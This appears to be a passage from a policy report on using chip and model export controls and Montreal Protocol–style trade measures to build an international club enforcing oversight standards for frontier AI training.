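The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese reaction. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to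 China* (Faisal, 2026) explained that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The companion bills deal with chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the location of the advanced AI chips they export, or monitor inventories of them. The second bill is a response to smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing his company's chips are reaching China illegally.

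The MATCH Act threatens both Dutch revenue and Dutch authority. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, and Faisal reports that ASML expects to earn about 20% of this year's revenue in China. The $9 billion estimate may now be too high, because it assumed a ban on servicing that negotiators have since softened to a requirement for American permission. That requirement would still give Washington a say over whether a Dutch company can repair Dutch machines.

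The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden then backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in the dispute, but it was relaying Politico's reporting.

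Supporters of the Act have a reasonable case. American companies are already under the stricter rules, and the policy costs them more whenever an ally permits a sale they must refuse. Four years of negotiation have not removed the differences between American and allied rules. But few governments would be more useful to a club than the Dutch government, and it would learn from the Act that cooperating with American controls in 2023 led to a demand for more in 2026.

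### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department has built a friendlier grouping around the same supply chain. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration when the initiative began in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Atlantic Council had earlier described the Netherlands as declining to sign despite repeated American overtures, but by late June The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed the country among the members.

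Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise very little. The text consists of beliefs and intentions, with verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "seek". Members intend to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technologies, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration includes no penalties or inspectors. It lists frontier models among the technologies on which members might work together. Its closest reference to safety is a statement that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, but it does not define "trustworthy" or mention how models should be trained.

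On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went somewhat further in the San Francisco Declaration. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an agency report based on a State Department release, describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies and proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience.

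Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted that the accord imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found that the accord also leaves open how members will carry out their commitments and what money they have to do so. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but it was only an intention, with no record of how much Congress had provided. Neither account describes any standard for AI safety or training. Membership is also a problem, because the group is meant to protect the chip supply chain but does not include the governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany.

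A third text, a statement on AI opportunity that 35 countries signed at a Pax Silica event in June, points away from training requirements. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction".

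Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its membership is still relevant to a club on training, because at least eight member countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, also signed the September call for control of frontier AI, as did the president of the European Commission. The call proposes common standards but gives its signatories nothing to withhold from countries that ignore them. Pax Silica brings together countries that make the hardware, but it places no requirements on developers. The Atlantic Council suggests that Pax Silica could be used to create a shared AI regulatory zone. If Washington wanted such a zone, the working group on security would be a natural place to start.

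### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls can also cover finished models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to allies and rivals alike. On 12 June it made Anthropic disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, according to The National. Their inclusion reflects an old principle in American law that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Access returned on 1 July.

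Anthropic said the department had warned that someone might compromise the models and that they might fall into the wrong hands. Helberg said the government wanted to manage releases carefully so that attackers didn't use the models against friends and partners. These are serious reasons, given what such models can do to computer networks, and a short delay may have been justified. But the order made no exception for the other G7 countries, so it barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 just as it barred a Chinese military laboratory.

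The order was in force when the EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, which was awkward because the coalition's members say they will try to share the full range of AI technology with trusted partners. Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was based on that understanding. The dispute over access then moved to Britain, another G7 partner. In September the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, and it reportedly withdrew the request in October.

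Restrictions like these reduce what a club can offer. Suppose reliable access to American chips and models is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and joining the club costs it $1 billion. If members can count on access 95% of the time and outsiders 75%, the extra access is worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If Washington cuts members off more readily, so that they can count on access only 80% of the time while outsiders stay at 75%, the extra access is worth only $500 million, and the country loses $500 million by joining.

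A written exemption for members would help, especially if it required the United States to consult them before issuing an emergency order and to renew the order every two weeks. An American president could still break this promise, but would be less likely to do so by accident.

### A licence that depends on how a developer trains

No current export control gives a developer a reason to supervise its training. Officials decide whether to allow a chip export based on the chips' destination, their owner and, broadly, their intended use. A careless developer in London can therefore buy the Blackwell chips denied to a careful one in Shenzhen. The destination matters for military reasons, but it is the wrong criterion for a training requirement.

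The nearest precedent is the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited the chips that most of them could import. Companies could get more generous treatment if their data centres met security standards. According to the Atlantic Council, the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to being placed in the second tier. The Trump administration withdrew the framework before companies had to comply. Although its conditions concerned theft and diversion of chips, the framework shows that officials could draft a licence that depended on a buyer's conduct as well as its location.

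A licence tied to the club's oversight standard would differ from present practice in several ways.

| | Present controls | Licence tied to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Buyers in or controlled from restricted countries, and listed companies | Also any developer with enough chips to train a frontier model |
| What officials examine | Destination, customer, intended use | Also training logs and a report from an accredited assessor |
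| When they examine it | Before shipment | Before the first shipment and each later one |
| What a breach costs | Fines and loss of future licences | Also a halt to new chips, spare parts and software updates |

The compute threshold determines how many chips trigger the licence. By the earlier estimate, a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 3,200 to reach Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. A club that set the trigger at 3,200 would cover many data centres that never train a frontier model, so it should let owners satisfy the licence's terms by showing that their data centres do other work.

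Many developers rent their chips, so the licence would have to require cloud companies to pass its conditions on to large customers. It would also need a shared register of those customers. Otherwise a developer could rent 3,000 chips from each of ten companies and stay below the trigger at each one, although training across ten sites is slower and harder.

Location tracking would help officials enforce part of this. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that it will require cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. Officials can use such software to confirm that a chip is still in the data centre named on the licence, but an assessor still has to inspect the logs to check whether a monitor read the transcripts from reinforcement learning.

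Chips keep working after they are delivered, so the club's leverage comes mostly from its ability to withhold future deliveries. How much that matters depends on how fast developers are adding compute. If leading developers double their compute every year, one that receives no new chips for six months ends up with about 71% of its rivals' compute (1/√2), and after a year with half. This would seriously harm a company in a close race, but would have little effect on one that had just finished building a large data centre and planned to use it for two years.

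### The exporter's own developers

The most serious flaw in the scheme is that American developers don't need an export licence to buy American chips at home. They could train in the United States without meeting the scheme's oversight condition, while Mistral and Cohere would have to prove their oversight to get the same hardware. The condition would be entirely new for developers in close allies, who have mostly been able to import these chips without a licence since the diffusion framework was withdrawn. The scheme is meant to spread the burden of oversight evenly, but it would put that burden on the smaller competitors.

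Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory attach the same condition to exports that end up in American data centres, because most of the AI chips that American developers use are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Taiwan would be very unlikely to try, since it depends on the United States for its defence. The United States would first have to bind its own developers by domestic law. The licence could then apply that law's requirements to buyers abroad, and a member with an equivalent law could issue licences itself, as the Dutch do for lithography machines.

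### When buyers would look elsewhere

Conditions also give customers a reason to find another supplier. After Congress put commercial satellites under weapons export controls in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts, and Congress loosened the rules in the 2013 defence bill. AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, and Chinese factories can't currently make enough of them to supply the world. But the Elcano Royal Institute expects many countries outside the American system to end up buying Chinese hardware and adapting to it, and a new licence would give them another reason to do so.

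Suppose a developer in an allied country spends $1 billion a year on American chips. The earlier example of monitoring during reinforcement learning added about 6% to total compute, or $60 million for this developer. Getting the same compute from another supplier would cost an extra $300 million, including more electricity and rewriting software, so the developer would pay for the monitoring and keep buying American chips. But if Washington might suddenly cut off its supply, at a cost to the developer of $2 billion, it would switch once it thought the chance of a cutoff in any year was more than 12%, since $60 million plus 12% of $2 billion is $300 million. If monitoring cost twice as much, the threshold would fall only to 9%.

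On these invented figures, unpredictable politics would drive buyers away sooner than a reasonable oversight condition would. Slow licensing would also set developers back, because with compute doubling every year, a developer that waits three months for its chips has 84% of the compute of a rival that doesn't. Members could limit both problems by giving developers with a current assessor's report an automatic licence and by setting a deadline for officials to object. They could also agree to stop deliveries only for a breach of the published standard, after a review by more than one government.

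Pax Silica's planned Pax Pass is an early step toward a similar fast lane. It would speed up shipments of AI hardware through Panama for partners whose cargo passes verification checks. Members could in principle reserve it for chips going to developers that meet an oversight standard, but saving a few days at a port would be worth much less to a developer than a guarantee that the next shipment will leave at all.

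## How the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that makes trade depend on membership. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap, non-toxic gases in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer and cataracts. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever in the world it escapes. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

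The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to fight fires. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze the halons. The parties later brought the deadlines forward, so industrialised countries gave up nearly all CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries had to do so by 2010.

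The limits in the treaty would have achieved little if companies could move their factories to a country outside it and ship the chemicals back. Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties to prevent this and to encourage every country to join, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

### Article 4, from chemicals to finished goods

The trade restrictions that governments adopted in 1987, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, extend in stages from ozone-depleting chemicals to goods made with those chemicals but not containing them.

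| Trade with non-parties | Rule for the original CFCs and halons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty taking effect | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1993, for developing countries only | The parties extended the ban to every party before it began |
| Imports of products containing them | List of products within three years, then a ban within a year of the list taking effect | The list took effect in May 1992, so the ban was due by May 1993 |
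| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decision within five years on whether a ban was feasible | The parties decided in November 1993 that it was not |

The export rule at first treated industrialised countries differently, discouraging their exports to non-parties rather than banning them. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have to report 100 tonnes of consumption instead of 80, and use less at home to stay within its limit. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban these exports outright.

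The list of products had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for foam). Customs officers could recognise most of these goods. The parties never drew up similar lists for chemicals they later added to the treaty. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the products could start.

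Products made with the chemicals were much harder to identify. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards and freeze food, among other uses. The treaty's expert panel on technology and economics reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces in some goods, at great expense, but that CFCs used as solvents in electronics would leave nothing to detect. The panel concluded that the cost of checking far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. In *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that it was "not feasible to impose a ban or restriction" on such goods "at this stage". They asked the panel to review the question regularly, but never adopted the ban.

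Article 4 also required parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, aid or credits for such exports. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

Each time the parties brought new chemicals under control, they extended the trade bans. Under the current text of Article 4, a country counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, even if it has joined the treaty. This mattered because countries were slow to ratify the amendments. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment.

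### The exemption for non-parties that met the controls

A non-party could avoid the import bans by doing what a party had to do. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, a meeting of the parties may allow trade with a non-party if it finds that the country fully complies with the limits on the chemicals and with Article 4, and the country has submitted data to show this. Complying with Article 4 includes cutting off trade with other non-parties. The 1987 wording allowed only imports from the exempt country, and the parties later extended the exemption to exports. UNEP lists a 1992 decision on applying the paragraph to Colombia.

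The exemption let a government stay out of the protocol without losing its trade, for example because its parliament was slow to ratify. But a government that had already met the limits would usually gain by joining, because it would get a vote and, if the country was poor enough, financial help.

### Entry into force, grace periods and the Multilateral Fund

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 governments, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested this device, called a minimum-participation clause, on students.

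The consumption test was harder to meet than the required number of ratifications. The OECD's figures for 20 large consumers, counting the European Community as one, total about 1.15 million tonnes in 1986, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The United States accounted for 32% of this, the Community for 30% and Japan for 12%. If either the United States or the Community had stayed out, almost all the others would have had to ratify. American and European companies therefore knew they would not have to cut production while their largest rivals remained free to expand. The treaty met both tests and took effect on 1 January 1989.

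Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person got ten extra years to meet each limit. Industrialised countries could produce up to 15% more than their own limits allowed, partly to supply these developing countries. Joining was therefore the safer way for a developing country to keep using CFCs, because member countries would stop supplying non-parties in 1993.

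The Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to create in London in June 1990, pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Industrialised countries contribute according to the UN budget scale. The committee that approves projects has seven countries from each group, and if it can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in both groups.

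The parties set the Fund's budget at $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover India and China. They then agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. Contributions had passed $2.5 billion by 2009, according to *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009). In 1997 the World Bank was managing $250 million of projects that would eliminate the use of more than 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year, or about $5,000 per tonne. Two UN agencies were paying between $7,000 and $8,000 per tonne.

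Compensation had side effects. The OECD found that some countries rapidly built new capacity to produce the chemicals so they could claim more money for closing it. Each proposal to tighten the limits also turned into a negotiation over money.

### Why South Korea, India and China joined

South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade measures worked. Its factories supplied 36% of domestic consumption of the chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of adapting far above what Korea expected to receive from the Fund. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined the Protocol in 1992. It later agreed not to draw on the Fund, after its consumption rose above the limit for developing countries and then fell below it again.

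However, electronics companies used CFCs largely as solvents, so most of their products contained none. Article 4 threatened those products through its ban on goods made with CFCs, which the parties judged infeasible the year after Korea joined. Korea may have responded partly to a threat that the parties could not have carried out. But it also still imported about half of its CFCs and exported goods such as refrigerators, and restrictions on that trade were easier to enforce.

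The trade measures alone did not persuade India and China to join. Both had domestic markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, and both made clear that they would join only if industrialised countries paid. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the Fund. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says India changed its mind because the market it could sell to was shrinking as other countries joined, and because the parties had promised it payments.

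Few developing countries other than Mexico joined before the London meeting, and many did afterwards. This timing alone can't show whether the Fund or the trade restrictions in Article 4 mattered more. Article 4 had been in the treaty since 1987, which suggests that the Fund did, but the parties also agreed in London to extend the export ban to industrialised countries, which made most of the world's CFCs. The bans on exports and on products would both start in 1993, so a government deciding in 1991 or 1992 had both the coming bans and the offer of money to consider.

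The OECD took a similar view. It said it was impossible to tell how much each incentive mattered, but thought the Fund brought in enough large countries for the trade measures to work on the rest. By 1997 only 24 countries, with a total of about 120 million people, remained outside the treaty, so a non-party had few countries left to trade the controlled chemicals with. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty.

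Later research gives some support to linking trade to environmental treaties. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. Because this finding is about liberalisation, it is only indirect evidence about the effect of threatening to restrict trade.

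### Barrett's case for a self-enforcing treaty

Barrett considers the trade restriction the main incentive to join the treaty and comply with it. Trade sanctions often fail because they also hurt the countries that impose them. If a government threatens to ban a neighbour's refrigerators, the neighbour may doubt the threat, because the ban would deprive the government's own shoppers of cheap ones.

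In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains why the threat was more believable in this case. Once a country limits its own CFCs, production can shift to countries without limits, which economists call leakage. The country's companies lose sales, and the ozone layer gets little of the protection the limits were meant to provide. Leakage makes it harder for a country to act alone, but a ban on imports from non-parties stops it, so members gain by carrying out the threat. Non-parties can see this and join before they lose their trade.

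The payments made the threat of trade sanctions easier to defend because they covered poor countries' extra costs, so joining left those countries no worse off. Without the payments, rich countries would have been using their markets to force poor countries to pay for a problem that the rich had mostly caused. In Barrett's account, the treaty needed both the payments and the threat of sanctions.

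Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, while the OECD gives dates on which the bans began. Both can be right, because the bans were legally in force, but the important producers and users joined before the harshest ones began, so no major non-party was left to punish. This also makes it hard to test the theory that the threat of restrictions persuaded countries to join, since if the threat fully worked, there would be no cases of countries being punished.

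Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving should also stop it from cheating, since it would gain no more by cheating than by leaving. His example is Russia, which warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadlines. The other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett thinks the hint worked. But Russia broke the limits in 1996, and the parties expected it to do so again in 1997. They also noted that Russia had introduced its own export controls, and recommended that it receive international funding to close its factories, so it isn't clear how much the hint contributed.

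### Rival explanations

**American self-interest.** Sunstein disputes that the treaty had to solve a prisoners' dilemma. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the United States would have gained from cutting its CFCs even if no other country had. The Environmental Protection Agency and the president's economic advisers both projected that ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the advisers found that the benefit of preventing them far outweighed the cost of controls. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and its production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. When it first called for international controls in 1983, it was asking other countries to adopt the same ban.

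This explains well why the United States led the negotiations, but it is less convincing about the countries that followed. If every government had expected to gain by acting alone, India and China would not have held out for money. Even if the United States was willing to act alone, it had a reason to want Article 4, because its cuts would protect Americans less if production moved abroad.

Few companies made CFCs, so controls had few opponents. DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer, and Imperial Chemical Industries had great influence over the British government, which resisted controls for years. In 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit. Sunstein suggests that it was worried about its public image, earned little from CFCs and expected to do better than foreign rivals in selling replacements. DuPont also warned that unless participation was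 as broad as possible, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the treaty. DuPont's position helps to explain both why governments wanted trade measures and why they found an agreement easier to reach.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs became available partly because of the treaty. In October 1986 DuPont announced that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. The treaty supplied those incentives by guaranteeing a market. Progress was then faster than even DuPont expected. In 1989 it forecast that methods without any fluorocarbons would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it raised the forecast to 49%. Some companies saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year.

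Falling costs are probably the most serious objection to crediting the trade measures alone. Joining became cheaper every year, so even a modest threat could have been enough. Falling costs also changed what customers wanted. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on products could take effect, while Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. China then brought its final deadline forward by five years. That looks more like a response to the market than to a ban, although the treaty had helped to create that market.

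Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, the chemicals were fairly cheap to replace, and the companies that made them were the best placed to make the substitutes. He still thinks the treaty's design made a large difference. Korea's decision supports him, because Korea had a growing CFC industry, high expected costs and little prospect of full compensation. India and China are better evidence for the Fund's influence, and the United States is better evidence for Sunstein's argument.

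### Smuggling in the 1990s

Illegal trade in CFCs grew as industrialised countries closed their CFC factories. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. That was less than 2% of what the 20 large consumers had used in 1986, but about half of what the European Union still used in 1994. *The Economist* wrote in 1997 that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami than CFCs.

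Owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators bought black-market CFCs because they were cheaper than the alternatives. The CFCs came from stockpiles, from countries in breach of the treaty, and from factories in developing countries that the grace period allowed to keep running. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits, so some smugglers labelled new ones as recycled. Others declared that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sold it there.

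Article 4 could do little about the smuggling, because most of it was between parties. The OECD partly blamed the separate deadlines for developed and developing countries. The grace period had helped attract developing countries to the treaty, but it also kept a legal trade going that smugglers could use as cover. The OECD argued that more money for developing countries would have let them phase out the chemicals sooner, which would have shortened the period of smuggling.

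In 1997 the parties agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of the chemicals, starting in 2000 at the earliest. They also barred any party still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. Some governments wanted to ban trade with any party that failed to set up a licensing system, but the parties rejected the idea.

### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

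The most serious known breach came two decades later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The gas takes about 50 years to break down, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily as old foam and equipment released what was left.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They had measured the air at remote stations around the world and calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north. Readings from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

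A year later, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed the search with stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to industrial areas to record a spike when polluted air blows over them. They used wind models to trace the spikes to their origin. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because so few stations are near other possible sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

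The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. In November 2019 the parties encouraged all governments to find and prevent illegal production and to report the causes of significant cases, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. In 2021 the scientists reported that emissions in 2019, both worldwide and from eastern China, had already fallen back to about their level before the increase.

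The parties ended most of the breach without restricting trade with China, so publicity and domestic enforcement can sometimes be enough. But the illegal production went on for about five years before anyone reported it. China was a party throughout, so the bans on trade with non-parties did not apply to it, and the production did not show up in its official data. Barrett's argument that a treaty able to stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating assumes that the other members notice the cheating. In this case they noticed because scientists were measuring the air independently of government reports.

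### The measures under world trade law

No country has challenged Article 4 in a formal trade dispute, so no tribunal has ruled on whether it is lawful. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, prohibits most import and export bans. It also requires members to treat the same product equally whichever member it comes from. A party that bought CFCs from one WTO member but refused them from another because the second had not joined the Protocol would seem to break both rules. Barrett considered the breach of the equal-treatment rule fairly obvious.

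The parties would have had a defence under the agreement's general exceptions. These allow measures that are necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or that conserve an exhaustible natural resource and are paired with domestic limits. The measures must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The OECD noted in the Protocol's favour that scientific panels had assessed the danger, most governments agreed on the need to act, and the parties limited their own production too. The exemption in paragraph 8 may have helped their case most, because it let the parties argue that they distinguished between countries by their conduct rather than by whether they had signed.

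The proposed ban on goods made with CFCs would have been harder to defend. It would have treated identical circuit boards differently depending on whether a factory had cleaned them with CFCs, and lawyers still disagree about how far trade law allows that. The parties dropped the ban for practical reasons, so they never had to settle the legal question.

The risk of a dispute fell as countries joined, and for the original chemicals it disappeared once every country had joined. It could return with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements for CFCs that do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. From 2033, the amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries that haven't accepted its limits. When the WTO wrote its account of the treaty, 50 parties had not ratified the amendment.

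## Whether non-party trade measures could work for AI

An AI club that copied the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would have to decide what trade to block. Each category of trade in Article 4 has a rough counterpart in AI.

| What Article 4 dealt with | Counterpart in AI | Example | Could officials recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical | A model, or paid access to one | A chatbot subscription | Usually, because the seller names the model |
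| A product containing it | Software or a device built on the model | A hospital's note-taking program | Often, if suppliers must declare which models they use |
| A product made with it but not containing it | Anything the model helped to produce | A car part that an engineer designed with its help | Almost never |
| Technology for making or using it | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | A rack of Nvidia processors | Yes |

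The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs was easier to enforce than a training requirement would be, because a training requirement concerns how a product was made. CFCs destroy ozone however a factory makes them, so a laboratory could tell from a sample whether the ban applied. But if two developers sell models that give equally good answers, and only one had a monitor read the transcripts from reinforcement learning, an importer couldn't tell from the answers which one it was. An AI club would therefore have to regulate products by how they were made from the start. Montreal's parties decided against doing this in 1993, when they chose not to restrict trade in circuit boards that factories had cleaned with CFCs.

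However, only a few companies train frontier models, whereas a great many factories used CFCs, and their goods looked like goods made without CFCs. A regulator could therefore investigate each frontier model once and put it on an approved list. Officials would then only have to check which model a product used.

A list wouldn't help with goods that a model merely helped to produce. Suppose a car contains parts and software from 20 suppliers, and each supplier has a 10% chance of having used an unapproved model. A strict ban, if it could be enforced, would exclude about 88% of such cars (1 − 0.9²⁰).

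### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest design for an AI trade measure. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws meet shared standards and whose regulators can reliably enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) adds that the scheme could begin with just a few major players.

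One version of the standards would require countries to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have to tell their regulator about the training procedures, data and hardware before they started training. This is a training requirement, but its compute threshold is a tenth of the EU's and would now cover many models well behind the frontier.

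A system that certifies countries protects trade secrets, because each government inspects its own developers and the international body inspects the governments. A small country could ask the international body to inspect its companies. The design borrows from aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the American regulator, the FAA, can keep out airlines from countries that fall short.

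The import ban is the weakest part of the proposal. A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would cover the car part in the table, so it would be broader than anything the parties to the Montreal Protocol tried to enforce. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their proposal also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the standards by taking direct control of a project.

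### When a member stops enforcing

Suppose a certified country with one frontier developer cuts its regulator's budget, and inspectors stop asking for training logs. The next audit finds that the country's laws are good but aren't being enforced. The organisation would probably offer help first, as the aviation agency did for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. If nothing improved, it would withdraw the country's certificate, and the other members' laws would then block the country's AI products and its chip imports.

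Governments usually hesitate to punish one another, because each would rather let someone else bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose certifying members only if they write the trade bans into law. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its law and risk losing its certificate.

The ban would also punish careful developers in the same country, along with foreign hospitals that used their models. Aviation regulators use a milder penalty. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 after finding that its regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. An AI club could similarly let customers keep the models they already used but refuse to approve new ones. The threat would be easier to believe because no hospital would suddenly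 lose a service, and the developer would still face pressure because it would soon be selling outdated models.

Such measures would be much harder to use against the United States, which supplies most of the models and designs most of the chips. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade of exits. In the five-player trade game described earlier, after one player leaves, the other four still do better by staying (17 tokens versus 14), but after a second leaves, the remaining three do better by leaving too (15 versus 12). The United States accounts for nearly half of the US-led club's share of a developer's profit, so its exit alone could have the effect of several exits.

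### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting chip sales instead of banning imports. Governments would first adopt similar domestic rules, including risk assessments before large training runs and evaluations during them. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonize the rules and monitor compliance. Members would then refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant. The restriction is meant to prevent "compute havens", which would attract careless developers as tax havens attract money.

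Belfield calls the plan by Trager and colleagues the most similar to his own. The main difference is that his agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. It could therefore catch a regulator being lenient towards a national champion, but developers would have to show more of their secrets to foreigners.

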